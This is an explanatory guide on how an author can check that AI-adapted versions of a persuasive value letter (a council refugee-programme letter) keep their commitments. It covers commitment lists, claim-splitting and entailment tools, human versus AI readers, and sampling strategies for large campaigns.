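- An entry with several parts is easy to tick too early. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that an AI checker often accepted a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. If the price and the teachers shared one entry, a checker who found the teachers might not notice that the price had gone.
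- A list of every detail makes every version fail. The cruder recipe in Fox and colleagues' study looked for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note contains so much.

A workable rule is to list two points separately if the AI could change one without changing the other, and to leave out anything the author wouldn't mind losing. For the refugee letter, this gives roughly the seven commitments C1 to C7.

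Each entry also needs enough context to keep its meaning. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a podcast about electric vehicles, but Smith may well oppose regulation of other things. Similarly, "safety matters more than savings" is broader than C7, which ranks safety above local savings only when the two conflict.

The author, not an AI, should then mark the entries that may not change. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade how much each medical detail mattered, their grades agreed little more than chance would predict (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With written criteria, a different pair of models scored 0.66. Doctors can write such criteria for all patients, but what matters in a value message depends on its author.

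The refugee letter's author might mark C2, C4, C5 and C7 as commitments whose meaning the AI must keep, though it can change their wording. The author might let it replace "on balance" with "all things considered", and drop C3 from a short version because C2 implies it.

### Checking in both directions

The author then looks for each listed commitment in the new text. A commitment survives if someone who has read only the new text could hold the author to it. Version A's "even if they cannot work" therefore preserves C3, though in different words.

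Next, the author goes through the new text claim by claim. For each claim that wasn't in the original, they ask whether they believe it and whether it is one of their own reasons for holding the view.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Claims that aren't in the original | the town promised a refuge | newcomers fill vacant jobs; a town that fills its jobs prospers |
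| What the author should do | check the promise and decide whether to adopt it | reject the draft |

Two of Version B's three claims are not the author's, and the third is stronger than they intended.

The totals separate these two versions well, but they can mislead. Here is an invented version that loses only C2:

**Version D**

> On balance, the council should renew its refugee programme for two years, including for people who cannot work. The programme costs each household 40 pounds a year, and it works only if the school gets two more teachers. Safety matters more than local savings when the two conflict.

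Version D keeps six of the seven commitments, but it omits the original's reason, and C7 has a different meaning even though its wording is the same. In the original, "safety" plainly meant the safety of people fleeing danger. A neighbour who worries about crime could now take it to mean the safety of the town, and read the last sentence as an argument against the programme.

A version that dropped only the words "on balance" would also score six out of seven, though it would merely make the author sound surer than they are. The author should therefore reject any draft that drops a marked commitment, whatever its score. They should also reread the remaining commitments together, in case one depended on something that was dropped.

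Partial deletions are the hardest to catch. Both of Fox and colleagues' better methods failed when a fact was deleted in one place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note. In the refugee letter, C2 and C3 overlap in this way. If the AI deletes "including those who cannot work", a checker may see "whatever they can contribute" and tick both entries. This matters only if the author wasn't willing to lose C3, in which case they need to look for a phrase that states it explicitly.

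### Tools for splitting and checking claims

Software can do some of this checking. Fact-checking systems typically use one AI model to split a text into separate claims and another to test each claim against a source. An author could use the same method to test the original's claims against the adapted version, and then the adapted version's claims against the original.

AI models can split factual writing into separate claims very reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. They found one that misstated its source and 13 that a reader couldn't understand without more context. *TriQua* (2026) examined how a system handled qualifiers, the details that limit a fact. Two AI judges estimated the error rate to be between 1% and 2.2%, although they disagreed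 about the kind of errors.

These figures don't apply to value messages, because many fact-checking tools are designed to discard value claims. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, first removes whatever can't be verified, then splits up the rest. It would keep the refugee letter's 40 pounds, but it should drop the claim that people fleeing danger are owed safety, because no evidence could settle it. It should also drop the ranking in C7. The author would get an accurate list that omits the value they wrote to defend. They can ask an ordinary chatbot to include value claims, but how often it would miss one is unknown.

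Claimify puts brackets around anything it has inferred from the context, so that users can see which words weren't in the source. An author could likewise ask the AI to bracket every claim it adds to a letter. They would still have to check the rest, because the AI may miss some of its own additions.

Testing whether one text supports a claim is harder than splitting. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 12 such tasks. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, GPT-4.1 83.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think 84.4. Scores varied widely between tasks, with OpenAI's o3 ranging from 67.8 to 92.2. Si and colleagues report that their own much smaller model, trained for this purpose, did better overall than GPT-5.2.

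*HalluGuard* (2025) gives a similar picture for Qwen3-32B, which averaged 77.6% on 11 sets of texts, with a low of 60.2% and a high of 90.0%. The measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

On this measure, a checker that guessed at random would score 50%, and so would one that accepted every claim. That makes the measure useful when most claims are fine.

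The choice of tool matters too. Metropolitansky and Larson judged entailment for 80 extracted claims and disagreed with the results from a prompted GPT-4o on five. They disagreed with the results from an older model built specifically to detect entailment on 12 or 32, depending on how they set it up.

Small error rates also add up over a letter. If a checker is right about each commitment 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it is right about all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 95% per commitment, the chance is about 70%. After a false alarm, the author only has to reread one sentence, but a missed deletion may go out under their name. A tool is therefore more useful for finding possible losses than for confirming that a letter has none.

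An entailment check also can't show whether the author accepts an addition. A good tool will flag both the promise in Version A and the jobs in Version B, because neither follows from the original letter. Only the author knows that they believe in the promise and consider the jobs a minor benefit.

General measures of writing quality can't replace these checks. In Huber and Niklaus's tests of rewritten arguments, AI ratings of persuasiveness and coherence rose in almost every set of texts, even though some of the rewrites cited sources that didn't exist. The two people who compared the originals with the rewrites agreed on which was better only 66% of the time.

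### A reader who has not seen the original

The author is badly placed to judge what the new text conveys, because they know what they meant and can fill any gap without noticing. A reader who hasn't seen the original has only the new text to go on, so the author can ask that reader open questions and compare the answers with the list. Here are invented answers from two readers.

| Question | Reader of Version A | Reader of Version B |
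|---|---|---|
| What does the writer want? | renew the programme for two years | renew the programme for two years |
| Why? | people in danger are owed safety, and the town promised | the town needs workers |
| How sure is the writer? | fairly sure | completely sure |
| What will it cost? | 40 pounds per household, and two teachers | it doesn't seem to cost anything |

Open questions work better here than leading ones. If the author asks "Does the writer think refugees are owed safety?", most readers of Version B will probably say yes, because it sounds like a view a supporter of the programme would hold.

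An AI could answer the same questions in seconds, but it may misjudge the strength of a position. Liu and colleagues compared human readers with GPT-5.4 on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". GPT-5.4 wrote 100 short arguments, 20 from each of five stances. Nine people then read all 100 without help from AI and chose the stance each argument expressed. GPT-5.4 did the same nine times for each argument, under its standard instructions. For each comparison, the table shows how many arguments met it according to most of the human readers and according to most of GPT-5.4's readings.

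| Stance given to the writer | Human majority recovered the stance | GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agree | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neutral | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Disagree | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The people recovered "disagree" from all 20 arguments, while GPT-5.4 consistently chose "disagree strongly", identifying the right side but exaggerating the strength. An author who relied on it to check a moderate letter might wrongly conclude that the draft was too strong and tone it down. GPT-5.4 might also treat "on balance" and "plainly" as the same.

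The human majority classified all 20 "agree" arguments as "disagree", so the writing itself had reversed the stance. Either a human reader or GPT-5.4 would have alerted the author to this, since GPT-5.4 also placed the arguments on the "disagree" side, though it usually overstated the disagreement.

This result comes from one AI model and one rather extreme proposition. A different prompt or more reasoning time might have helped, since those changes raised GPT-5.4's stance preservation in the larger experiment. The result is still a good reason not to make an AI the only reader, particularly when the author cares about strength.

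A single human reader isn't enough either. Individual people agreed with the human majority 74% of the time, compared with 47% for individual readings by GPT-5.4. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. For an important letter, two or three readers would be better than one. It also helps to have another person read the original and answer the same questions. If they also miss that it ranks safety over savings, the problem is in the author's own draft.

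The same readers can then consider new cases, such as the retired couple, the electrician and the price of 90 pounds. The author should write down their own answers first.

The author can ask the reader "Would the writer of this letter want the town to help this couple?" rather than "Should the town help this couple?" The second question invites the reader's own opinion, and a kind reader of Version B may say yes despite its argument. If the reader answers the first question with "probably not, they couldn't work", the author has found a change of scope that didn't show in the word count, the tone or the recommendation. "I can't tell" is also a useful answer, because the original letter made the writer's view clear.

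### Comparing the versions and signing them all

An author who writes to several audiences can make a table with a row for each commitment and a column for each version. Any row that differs between columns needs an explanation. The equal-length comparison described earlier helps show whether the AI cut something for space or because a particular audience would object to it.

Different reasons in different columns aren't necessarily a problem, because the author may believe all of them and each audience may get the one it finds most relevant. The author should look more closely when a reason is decisive in one version but minor in another, or when the versions rank the same two values differently. Each version could then pass a check on its own even though together they attribute contradictory views to the author.

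Last, the author imagines a town hall meeting where every recipient can read every version, and asks, "Would I sign each of these here?" This tests more than whether the author approves of each letter on its own, because a resident who received Version B could point to the price in Version A and ask why nobody mentioned it.

The question can lead an author to reject an acceptable version. Someone who writes tenderly to a bereaved family and bluntly to the council about the same dangerous road might feel awkward if each saw the other's letter. Awkwardness about tone isn't evidence that the argument was altered. The author should ask whether they would have to withdraw or correct anything if all the audiences were present.

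A version that should fail can also pass this check. An author whose view changed while they worked with the AI may willingly sign every version, so they should have the list from the first step in front of them. Imagining an audience may also have little effect on busy people. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments left most AI paragraphs unedited, and general warnings didn't change that. Authors who want a stronger safeguard can let readers compare the versions, for example by adding a link to the others at the bottom of each letter.

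### When there are too many versions to read

An author can carry out all six steps for a letter with three or four versions, but not for a campaign that sends a different text to each of 10,000 people. Liu and colleagues' readers needed about four hours just to choose one of five stances for each of 100 arguments of up to 100 words, or about 2.4 minutes per argument. At that rate, one person would need about 400 hours to read 10,000 letters once, without checking any reasons or downsides.

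LLM judges can reduce the reading, but they miss many faults. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 letters omit a commitment the author marked, and a judge performs as well as Fox and colleagues' better method did on medical notes. It would flag 185 of the 500 faulty letters and 589 of the sound ones. Someone would have to read 774 letters instead of 10,000, but 315 faulty letters would still go out. A judge might do much better on short letters with a fixed list of commitments, but no study has measured this.

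A campaign could also check a sample of the letters, restrict the AI to approved reasons, or lock certain sentences.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | people fully check a random selection | misses rare faults and faults in small groups |
| Approved reasons | the AI may use only reasons from the author's list | a true but minor reason can appear as the main one |
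| Locked sentences | software rejects any letter without certain exact sentences | the surrounding text can undermine them |

Sampling gives the author an estimate of how common faults are. If they check n letters at random and find none with a fault, the highest fault rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 letters, p is about 3%, so up to 300 of the 10,000 letters could still be faulty. Checking 300 letters would lower p to about 1%, or 100 letters. The formula doesn't show where the faults are. If the AI altered the reason only for a group of 50 devout readers, a random sample of 100 letters would miss the group about 60% of the time. The author should therefore include letters from every audience in the sample.

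A list of approved reasons prevents the AI from inventing a promise or a vacancy. The author writes down, for example, eight reasons they believe, and the AI chooses among them for each reader. But an author who sees jobs as a small bonus might list them, and the AI might then give jobs as the only reason in its letter to every reader who cares about prosperity. Those readers would misjudge how much jobs matter to the author's case, even though every sentence was the author's own. The author can prevent this by requiring the main reason in every letter and allowing the others only as additions.

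Locked sentences are the cheapest of the three methods, since ordinary software can check for an exact match without an AI. The refugee author could lock the wording of C2, C4, C5 and C7. Yet a letter can contain the locked words of C2 and still demote the duty, as in this invented passage:

> The real reason to renew the programme is that newcomers fill vacant jobs. Some sentimental souls would add that people fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute.

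A search for the exact wording of the safety clause would find it here. It would be safer to lock a whole paragraph at the start of the letter and let the AI write only what follows. That leaves less to personalise, and the AI could still contradict the paragraph later.

These methods have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense, though the combination is also untested. Locking protects the main reason and the tradeoff, the approved list controls what the AI can add, and people who read a sample of the versions for each audience can check whether the added text undermines the rest.

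A campaign can also write fewer versions. Personalisation added little persuasive force in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If that holds for letters, a campaign that sends five versions instead of 10,000 may lose very little, and its author can check all five in full.
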